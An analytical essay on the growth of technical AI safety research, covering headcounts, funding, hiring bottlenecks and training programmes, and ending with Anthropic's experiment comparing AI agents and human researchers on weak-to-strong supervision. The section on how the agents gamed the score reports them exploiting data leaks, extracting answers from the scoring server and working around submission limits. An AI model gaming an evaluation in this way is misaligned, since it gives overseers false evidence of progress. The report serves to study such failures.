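Capabilities research also seems to be growing faster. A reader of McAleese's post pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine-learning papers doubles roughly every two years. The reader estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If that continued while technical safety grew at 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall by about a tenth every year. The gap in growth rates may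 be smaller, since the 21% is probably an underestimate and company headcounts include people hired to serve customers.

Computing power has grown faster still. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With safety staff growing 21% a year, the new capacity per safety researcher roughly doubles every year. Safety researchers control little of this capacity, so the ratio is more useful for judging how fast the systems they study may change than how large their own experiments are.

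Publication counts are more encouraging. ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, and 999 (8.3%) concerned AI safety. In 2019, those two conferences and a third, NeurIPS, accepted nine safety papers, or 0.3% of their total. A language model classified the papers by reading every title and abstract, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics such as factual accuracy is fuzzy. The figures may also overstate safety's share of all AI research, because companies have commercial reasons to publish safety work and keep their capabilities methods secret.

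Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the established safety organisations. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was accessible. This supports the critics who say McAleese missed academics, although many of the additional papers may have little to do with the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

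The new papers also cluster in a few topics. Of 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 657 are about interpretability. Only nine are about AI control, which seeks ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and only five are about model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Part of this gap arises because much safety work appears in reports and blog posts rather than at conferences. Still, a newcomer to the largest topic will have many more colleagues and competitors for the same ideas than in an average topic.

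### Grants and company spending

Funding has grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

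The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to raise or give money, covers other funders too. Its largest entries are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
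| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Together these funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.75 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because many of the entries are best guesses and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it gave in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also spends its AI resilience money on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient differs from the funder's own because the two cover different sets of grants.

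It is hard to tell how much of this pays for alignment research in the narrow sense. The AI Security Institute launched a fund explicitly for such research, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, enough for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to a UK government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is an average of £450,000 a project, and the Alignment Project sets a maximum of £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, which its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives as $7.5 million. At that exchange rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed to its wider portfolio in 2025.

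Large grants do not always bring many new people into the field. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had been AISI's chief scientist. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* reports that its founding team came from AISI and Timaeus, a small research non-profit, and that more researchers from both have since joined. McAleese had already counted both organisations, so in a new count like his, these people would move from two old entries to a new one without adding to the total.

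The grant may still produce a good deal of research, because the same people can now afford more computing power and colleagues. Resolution writes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it expects to need still more of both. NeuronFeed reports in *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* that $52 million of the money depends on hiring targets and computing requirements.

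Other organisations have also received large sums for their size. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, had 10 FTEs on McAleese's list, and Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. FAR.AI, with 15 FTEs on the list, reported more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Because commitments can cover several years, dividing a year's commitments by the number of researchers would overstate what each has to spend that year.

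The AI companies may spend more on alignment than some of these funders do, but outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic told the Bloomberg columnist that safety is part of all its key teams and not a separate function, which may well be true but makes it hard to define what share of its resources goes to safety. The 77% rise in OpenAI's safety and alignment workweeks doesn't show what share of its staff does this work. The best-known figure for computing power is still the 20% that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered.

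### Does a small field mean a high marginal return?

A common argument for joining the field is that so few people work on alignment that one more must make a large difference. This argument from neglect relies on diminishing returns, meaning a λ below 1. If two fields differ only in size, one more person adds 2.9 times as much in a field of 600 as in a field of 20,000 at λ = 0.7, and 8.2 times as much at λ = 0.4.

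This advantage is substantial, but lower productivity in the smaller field could cancel it. At λ = 0.7, the advantage disappears if researchers in that field make a third as much progress for the same effort because they lack good methods or clear measures of success. The advantage also shrinks as people respond to the argument by joining the field. At λ = 0.4, growth of 21% a year lowers the next person's contribution by about 11% a year if nothing else changes.

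The argument is strongest when a field has many good ideas that nobody has had time to try. There is some evidence that technical AI safety is such a field. The *Shallow review* divides it into about 70 research agendas, which leaves fewer than nine of McAleese's 604 FTEs for each on average. Coefficient writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It is in a good position to judge because it sees many proposals, though it is also trying to recruit. An agenda can also be neglected because it is unpromising, and the *Shallow review* keeps a "graveyard" of agendas that are no longer active.

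Where there are few workable problems, a small headcount may mean that people have tried and given up. In McAleese's lists, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, leaves technical research in 2024 and reappears as an advocacy group. Conceptual research is the most neglected part of his list, with only 12 people at organisations devoted to theory, but perhaps nobody knows how to make good use of a 13th. New people might see openings that the others missed. Coefficient is betting on this with an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

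Comparisons with other scientific projects don't show how many people alignment could use. In the discussion of McAleese's post, one participant used ChatGPT to estimate that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 2,000, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That is a reasonable view of the stakes, but it doesn't show that more people would be useful. The genome project could divide the genome among about 20 centres and measure how much remained, neither of which is possible with conceptual problems in alignment.

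Newcomers need experienced supervisors, even when there are plenty of good problems to work on. By McAleese's totals, about half of the technical researchers in 2025 had joined since 2022, so experienced supervisors are likely to be scarce. Newcomers also need computing power. DIGIT reports that the Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud credits. Spread over 60 projects, the full amount would give each about £83,000, enough to pay for many experiments on small models but not to train a large one.

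More funding can ease the shortage of computing power, but funding has grown faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient's annual commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the number of technical researchers, at McAleese's growth rate, rose by about half. If money and people are complements, an additional researcher is now worth more than in 2024 and an additional dollar is worth less. For someone who can do alignment research well, the case for doing it rather than taking a well-paid job and donating is therefore stronger than it was two years ago.

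An earlier Coefficient call for technical safety research showed signs of the same imbalance. Granted AI, a grant search service, reports that the funder expected to spend roughly $40 million and was open to spending substantially more, depending on the quality of the applications. However, more money does not automatically produce more researchers. Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, so some of the increase will go to people who already work in the field. It also says that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time, so for some projects the shortage may be of grantmakers to assess them.

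## What employers, funders and training programmes report

Many employers in AI safety turn away promising newcomers because nobody on their staff has time to supervise them. John Teichman reached this conclusion in late 2025 after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field and included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. His report, which MATS published in 2026, is a synthesis of impressions and gives no count of how many people held each view.

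A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse. An organisation may therefore have money for more juniors but be unable to use them, so it looks for people who can set their own research agenda and work with little help from the start. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision, so employers rely more on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. A few larger organisations had room for more people but faced internal limits on headcount.

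AI tools have made employers more selective still. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had changed completely in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features of a program alone. Interviewees had seen senior engineers get more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code and send it back. Junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers predict that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people who can choose good research questions and direct AI systems. This prediction fits the ten-month project described earlier, in which AI shortened the coding but people still had to exercise judgement.

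### What changed between 2024 and 2025

MATS had asked similar questions in 31 interviews in early 2024. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, Connectors develop new agendas, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. Safety teams at AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted another Connector, since a typical small organisation already had a founder with a vision and needed people to carry it out.

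Yams and colleagues began their 2024 interviews to check the common claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders. They found that this was true mostly of mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed leaders with social skills more than leaders with original ideas.

In late 2025, technical organisations still wanted Iterators for immediate work, but most of those interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. In 2024, very small organisations were generally short of funding, whereas Teichman describes organisations that have funding but lack supervisors, which is consistent with the rapid growth in grants since 2024.

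The two sets of interviews do not establish a trend, because the later set was smaller and also covered policy and governance. Teichman also told a reader that he had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. The 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs conflicted, so their accounts of whom they were failing to hire at the time deserve more trust than their forecasts.

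Even an accurate account of whom employers want does not show how much progress a hire would produce. According to yams, many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Yams inferred that each research agenda could absorb more than 100 more Iterators with enough managers and money. A reader had objected that once 100 people work on interpretability, they have probably already taken most of the easy ideas. Both could be right, because a team may want to run many experiments that would teach the field little.

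Existing employers are also poor judges of people who would start something new. Another reader compared asking employers how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A researcher with a new agenda might be most valuable outside the organisations MATS interviewed.

MATS has a stake in the answers because it trains people for these jobs. However, the finding that juniors are plentiful and supervisors scarce is more credible because it does not favour a programme that mostly trains juniors. Teichman's recommendations, such as standard evaluations written by mentors, are closer to the programme's interests.

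### More fellows than entry-level posts

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) quotes an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. That is more than three times the 604 full-time technical researchers on McAleese's list. If the organisations on that list grow by 21% a year, they will add about 130 posts, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows. Fellows' actual odds are better, because some complete more than one fellowship, some return to their studies, and universities and unlisted organisations hire too. Still, most fellows cannot expect a new post at an established safety organisation within the year.

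Advertised vacancies look even less promising for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) lists 69 posts that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had senior titles, including chiefs of staff as well as research leaders. The sample is small, its compiler is anonymous, and it leaves out posts filled through personal contacts, even though Teichman's interviewees rely heavily on such contacts. The result agrees with the interviews but adds little support to them.

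Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the same reviewer who estimated the number of fellows, citing research that was unpublished at the time. MATS made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 programme, or 5.5%.

Many programmes with long queues of applicants still leave places empty. A reader of Thomas-Walters's post, who has rated applicants for ML4Good's AI safety training camps, suggests one possible reason. A programme may set an absolute standard, find that 15 of 100 applicants meet it, and run with 15 participants even though it has room for 25. Whether the empty places are a waste depends on how well the organisers can judge applicants.

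Some evidence suggests that those who select researchers judge them imperfectly. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and later revised the ratings. The average hardly moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one assessor's view of a small group. If it is typical, very strict selection excludes some of the exceptional researchers who account for much of a field's output, and the first person below the cut-off may be nearly as valuable as the last one above it.

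Grantmakers are scarce as well. Julian Hazell, who used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work in AI safety. If the main funders give the $1.75 billion they expected to give in 2026, each grantmaker will have to allocate $29 million to $58 million on average. Ryan Kidd of MATS, in a reply to Thomas-Walters, writes that AI safety grantmaking organisations are struggling to hire. Grantmakers must know the field well enough to tell good proposals from bad ones, so funders compete with research organisations for some of the same experienced people.

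### What one more junior or one more supervisor adds

Assume that one supervisor can support five juniors. This ratio is an assumption, at the low end of the five to ten additional Iterators that yams thinks one manager makes it possible to hire. Assume also that a supervised junior completes one useful project a year, that an unsupervised junior completes none, and that supervisors do no research of their own. With J juniors and S supervisors, the number of projects is then

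P = min(J, 5S)

which means whichever of J and 5S is smaller. A field with ten supervisors and 50 juniors completes 50 projects a year, an average of 0.83 for each of its 60 people.

A 51st junior has no supervisor and adds nothing. An 11th supervisor makes room for five more juniors and, if five are waiting, adds five projects. Juniors and supervisors are extreme complements in this case. If juniors can manage a fifth of a project a year alone, the 51st junior adds 0.2 projects, and the 11th supervisor adds four by raising five juniors from 0.2 to one project each.

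The supervisor deserves only part of the credit, because the new team also needs five paid juniors. Yams suggests that if an organisation could not have hired a team of five to ten without its manager, the manager is responsible for about half of the team's output, and so is worth 2.5 to five employees. A funder who pays for all six people gets five projects, the same return per person as from the existing teams. On these assumptions, the field can grow without diminishing returns as long as the numbers of juniors and supervisors grow in proportion.

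The field's gain also depends on where the supervisor comes from. If an organisation promotes a researcher who was completing two projects a year alone, the gain falls from five projects to three. If it hires a supervisor away from another organisation, and nobody takes over supervising the juniors left behind, the field gains nothing. The employer will see a very valuable hire in both cases.

With 45 juniors instead of 50, the answer reverses, and another junior adds a full project while another supervisor adds nothing. Programmes with empty places may be short of juniors who meet their standard in the same way, so there can be a shortage of very good juniors and a surplus of others at the same time.

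AI agents could raise or lower the number of juniors each supervisor can support. If agents let each junior produce twice as many draft results, but each supervisor can still check only five a year, 25 juniors will fill the time of ten supervisors and the other 25 will have no one to check their work. If agents instead help each supervisor reliably check twice as many results, ten supervisors can support 100 juniors. Teichman's account of juniors who accept bad code suggests that employers have so far seen more of the first effect. The example treats supervision as a single skill. How scarce senior judgement will remain is a harder question, because it depends on which results people can check.

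Hiring research managers is one way to get more supervision without finding another senior scientist. They handle planning, coordination and personal support, so the scientist can concentrate on the research. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what its research managers had added, and the median mentor reported accomplishing 10% more. If one manager serves ten mentors (again an assumed ratio) and the mentors put the gain into supervision, the effect is the same as adding one mentor. The 10% figure is the mentors' own estimate of the benefit of a service that MATS provides to them.

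People with such skills are easier to find than scientists with good judgement about alignment. Yams and colleagues report that organisations often successfully hire Amplifiers who have little experience of AI safety, whereas Iterators from outside can need six months or more of further training and Connectors are almost impossible to recruit from outside. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that training more Amplifiers is the easiest way to build the field. In a 2024 reply to yams, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team similarly said that managers were the most important people the team was then trying to hire, though it wanted managers who had worked in a research or engineering environment.

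Juniors can also become supervisors. If one in five does so after three years, each supervised junior adds an average of a fifth of a supervisor, and so one more project a year from then on, which equals the junior's own output. A field that stops taking juniors because they are unproductive now will have fewer supervisors later, but this is a loss only if the juniors would have had enough time to become useful.

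### Whether training programmes add researchers

MATS has the best-known record of alumni outcomes. In a 2025 recruitment post, it reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded organisations in the area that are still active. Fellowships in general cannot place 80% of their fellows in the organisations that McAleese counted, because if the 2026 fellows joined at that rate, the technical field would more than triple in a year.

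"Working on AI safety" also covers very different situations. MATS followed 36 people who stayed on for additional research after an earlier programme in 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, only 6% (about two people) had joined a technical safety organisation, and 17% had found no job. Some of them probably found posts later, but an independent researcher without a supervisor may produce much less than one in a good team.

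These percentages don't show what would have happened without MATS. Kidd cites an older alumni survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme, while 10% of alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. The 78% combines two quite different degrees of confidence, and Thomas-Walters notes that only 46% of alumni answered. She also points out that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, and that people this determined might have entered the field anyway.

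Even if the alumni are right about themselves, a placement adds a researcher only if the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose 80 people enter the field through a programme. If 60 of them would have entered six months later without it, the programme has added 20 people and gained 30 researcher-years from the other 60. But if employers had other, equally good candidates for all 80 posts, it has added almost no research and has mainly saved them the work of searching.

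In a more recent MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, the 123 alumni who chose to answer most often named better research or technical skills as a benefit of the programme (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Better skills add to what the field can do. The other three benefits, with 75 mentions in total, help a person win a particular post, so part of their effect may be to change who gets it. They still help the field when employers find it hard to judge candidates, but by less than their effect on one person's career suggests.

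Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no connection to the programmes, examined what 17 of them had published. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. After her post appeared, ML4Good published an assessment that includes a response rate and the full cost per outcome, and it plans to add a comparison group.

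She proposes comparing applicants who just missed a place with those who just got one. The first group should be nearly as good as the second, so later differences between them should mostly come from the programme. Organisers already have the admissions scores and can find many of the outcomes in public career records. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

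The reader who had rated applicants for ML4Good doubted that this would capture the main benefit. In their experience, the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a study of people near the cut-off would miss them. When another reader raised a similar point about exceptional participants, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without a fellowship. Her design would estimate the return to an additional place, which would help a funder decide whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70, but not whether the programme should exist at all.

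Some readers wanted a stronger test, with MATS choosing at random among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows and would not accept anyone else. He added that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. So the shortage that Teichman found among employers also limits the training programmes and makes it harder to test whether they work. Kidd also says that Coefficient has done detailed evaluations of MATS but has not published them.

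### The cost of an additional research year

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and runs training, commissioned models to compare programmes that bring people into the field. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, meaning one year of work, done now, by an average research scientist at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant the models calculate

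Q = s · a · ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

over 60 years. Here s is the value of the person's job relative to a research scientist's, and a is ability. Inside the integral are hours of research (h), relevance of the topic (r), productivity relative to the person's peak (p), a discount for later research (d) and the probability of staying in AI (k). The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

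In the simplest worked case from the Center for AI Safety, an event for 100 researchers costs $100,000 and shifts their work slightly towards safety, so that every later year counts for an additional 0.01 research years. Over 60 years each participant adds 0.6, the group adds 60, and the programme buys 600 research years per million dollars. For the real programmes aimed at professionals, allowing for productivity, people who leave the field and the discount for later research lowers the results about 14-fold. The final estimates are:

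| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden behaviour in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
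| Workshop at a large conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a large conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event's estimated cost is about $35 per research year, which is hard to believe. The event cost only about $15 per person, and the estimate depends on many guests doing slightly more relevant research for years afterwards. A small error in the assumed size of that change would greatly alter the result. The Center also expects social events to scale less well than workshops, so a second or third one would not produce the same gain.

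One year of a talented scientist's work counts as 84 in the model. The Center assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability and moves from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before the discounts. These numbers are judgements by the Center and the people it consulted, and the Center ran several of the programmes itself. It offers the models as a starting point for discussion.

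Some of the weights conflict with what employers report. The models count a professor as ten research scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a research scientist. The member of Anthropic's interpretability team who replied to yams wrote that one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. The models also give no direct credit to grantmakers or to managers who do no research, and the Center for AI Safety acknowledges that the models leave out threshold effects, such as the point at which supervisors run out. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a programme that trained a 51st junior would count as productive in these models but add nothing to the field.

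Discounting later research most affects the estimated value of programmes for young people. The Center assumes that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, mainly because early work can shape a small field. At that rate, one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when an undergraduate midway through a degree might finish a PhD. Someone who expects better models to make later research 20% more valuable each year would value a research year now at only 0.23 of one in eight years' time. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 26, which could change whether programmes for students or programmes for professionals look like better value. The discount rate has much less effect on rankings within each group. The order of the professional programmes never changes, and among the student programmes only the student group moves far, from first place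 at very high discount rates to joint last at very low ones.

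## An experiment on one open problem: nine AI agents and two human researchers

How much one more researcher adds depends partly on how well AI agents can already do the same work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compare the two directly on an open alignment problem. Two of them worked on it for seven days, and then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for five. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 is roughly the best result one could hope for, the two researchers reached 0.23 and the agents 0.97.

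### The problem and its score

The problem is weak-to-strong supervision, or how to train a capable model when the only teacher is less capable. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the problem in this form in 2023, and Leike is one of Wen's co-authors.

A small model labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and researchers train a larger model on those labels. If the larger model imitates the small one, it will repeat its mistakes. But the larger model has already learned a great deal in its earlier training, so flawed labels may be enough to show it what the task is, and it may then do the task better than the small model.

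The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the study's published code, gives the formula as

PGR = (transfer − weak) / (strong − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "transfer" is the student's accuracy after training with the teacher's help, and "strong" is the accuracy the student would reach if trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.23. A method that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. At a PGR of 1, the student in this example would still get a fifth of its answers wrong.

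Wen and colleagues used two small public models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They wanted a large gap between the two, a teacher that did better than chance, and models small enough to train in under two hours. They prepared three datasets, each with two possible answers per question. The first covers which of two chat replies is better, the second whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the third whether a piece of code is correct. Each dataset has one test set similar to the training data and another that is different or harder. The second mathematics test set, for example, uses questions from the AIME, an American school competition.

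The agents developed their methods on the chat data alone. Wen and colleagues kept the mathematics and coding questions for later tests, because agents had found many ways to answer them without using the teacher's labels or the student's abilities.

### What the researchers and the agents did

The two researchers took four methods from earlier papers and adjusted them to get the best score. The simplest trains the student on all of the teacher's labels. Another uses only the teacher's high-confidence labels. A third uses no labels and tries to draw out the student's existing knowledge. The fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best of the four scored 0.23 on the chat data.

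Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, which did not contain the correct answers. It could send predictions to a server and get back a score, post findings on a forum that the other agents could read, and share code. The agents proposed hypotheses, trained models, studied the results and decided what to try next. They used about 800 agent-hours over the five days. Computing and the use of Claude cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

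Anthropic describes these as "five further days", and the agents had the code for the researchers' four methods from the start. The agents therefore reached 0.97 by building on a week of human work.

### One of the agents' methods

One of the agents' more successful methods corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. For the chat data it works roughly as follows:

1. Before any new training, show the student the same two replies several times, in different wordings and in both orders. Record how strongly it prefers one reply each time.
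2. For each pair of replies, note how confident the teacher is, which reply the student prefers on average, how much that preference varies, and whether teacher and student agree.
3. From these facts, estimate how often the teacher is wrong about pairs of this kind.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's preference, giving the teacher less weight where it seems unreliable. This produces a probability that the first reply is better.
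5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its improved answers to correct the labels again, and repeat.

Suppose the student assigns a 70% probability to reply A being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right about 60% of such pairs, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 61%, and the corrected label still favours A. If the teacher is right about 90% of them, the probability of A falls to 21% and the corrected label favours B.

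This method reached a PGR of 0.78. A much simpler one, which reached 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, though some came from directions they had expected to fail. One method, which they called "alien", keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit how the student's internal representations group similar examples. It reached 0.75.

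### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A method developed on one dataset may exploit that dataset's quirks. To check for this, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in coding. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

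The mathematics result is the best evidence that the agents found something real, because they had developed the method without using that dataset. The coding results show that success on two kinds of question does not guarantee success on a third.

Anthropic also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The gain was 0.5 points, small enough to be noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as the label-correcting one described above, which had scored 0.78. They report no such test of the method that scored 0.97, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method failed this test, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the tested method the most effective.

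They suspect they did not draw out enough of what the larger model knew. On the company's own data, the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, and they had asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. One failure is little evidence about the agents' other methods, but this was the only trial under realistic conditions, and the agents' advantage disappeared in it.

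Weak-to-strong supervision may also be easier than the problem it stands in for. Internet text contains many human opinions about what makes a good reply, so even a poor teacher may only need to point a model trained on that text towards the right ones. People supervising a system on questions nobody has answered will not have that advantage. Wen and colleagues tried to make sure that the student could not solve the tasks from memory alone, but the label-correcting method still works only if the student already tends to favour the right answers.

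### How the agents gamed the score

Agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to the problem. They used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers, recovered some correct answers from the scoring server, and checked code directly instead of learning from the teacher. According to Wen and colleagues, none of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the authors closed the loopholes. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

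The agents also had a subtler advantage that disqualification does not remove. They could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could try many versions of a method and keep whichever scored best, partly by luck. If 100 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 0.05, the best score would be about 0.12 too high on average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited attempts made their test data more like practice data. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

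The size of this effect on the 0.97 is unknown. It probably does not explain most of the gap to 0.23, because the same method also did well in mathematics, where the agents had not spent days selecting versions that scored well by chance. But a single final test on new chat data would have given a more reliable headline figure.

### Whether the comparison was fair

If the two researchers worked ten hours a day, they spent 140 hours on the problem, and the agents spent almost six times as long. The difference in hours matters less to an employer than the cost. If an hour of a researcher's time, including computing, cost about $130, the two efforts cost about the same. The agents also finished two days sooner.

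The difference in their tasks is harder to excuse. The researchers adjusted four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The 0.23 therefore shows how well those methods work after a week of tuning, and is weak evidence of what two people could have invented in the same week. With the same freedom, the researchers might have done much better. They might well have tried the simple two-stage method that reached 0.68, since it is a small change to one of the methods they tuned, the one that uses only confident labels.

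Two people are also too few to represent human researchers, who differ greatly in what they produce. Both were authors of the study and knew the problem well, which should have helped them, but neither had a reason to compete hard against the agents. Anthropic benefits commercially when Claude does well, but Wen and colleagues published the failed trial on Sonnet 4 and the agents' tricks, which a purely promotional study would probably have left out.

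A fairer experiment would recruit outside researchers, give them the same budget and freedom as the agents, and score both sides once on data that neither had seen. No independent team seems to have published such a test or a replication, although Anthropic released the code and data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes a later setup in which five agents running on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel on the same alignment failure. A separate evaluator keeps the held-out test data isolated.

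Anthropic chose this problem for its single objective score, and even a perfectly fair contest on it would not show how well agents do on other problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the papers they produced. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, these agents had a little more time than Anthropic's, but they lacked a score to show them whether they were making progress.

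### Who chose the directions

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team started with a different research direction. The agents on the second team had no separate directions and soon converged on a few methods, mainly forms of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The first team scored 0.97, and the second scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. As Trammell warned about AI teams in general, copies of one model tend to share the same biases.

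The directions were short and deliberately vague. Anthropic's examples include using interpretability tools and giving data points different weights. The directions apparently raised the score by almost 0.3, more than the researchers' best method achieved in total. But this compares only one team with directions and one without, so some of the difference could be luck.

The researchers supplied these directions. Anthropic writes that "we prompted each one" with a different starting point, and Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Import AI 454* that a human assigned them. Neither Anthropic nor Clark says whether the researchers thought of every direction themselves or had help from Claude. The researchers also chose the problem, prepared the data, built the scoring system and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, so Clark undercounts their work when he calls proposing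 directions the only meaningful human role in the research.

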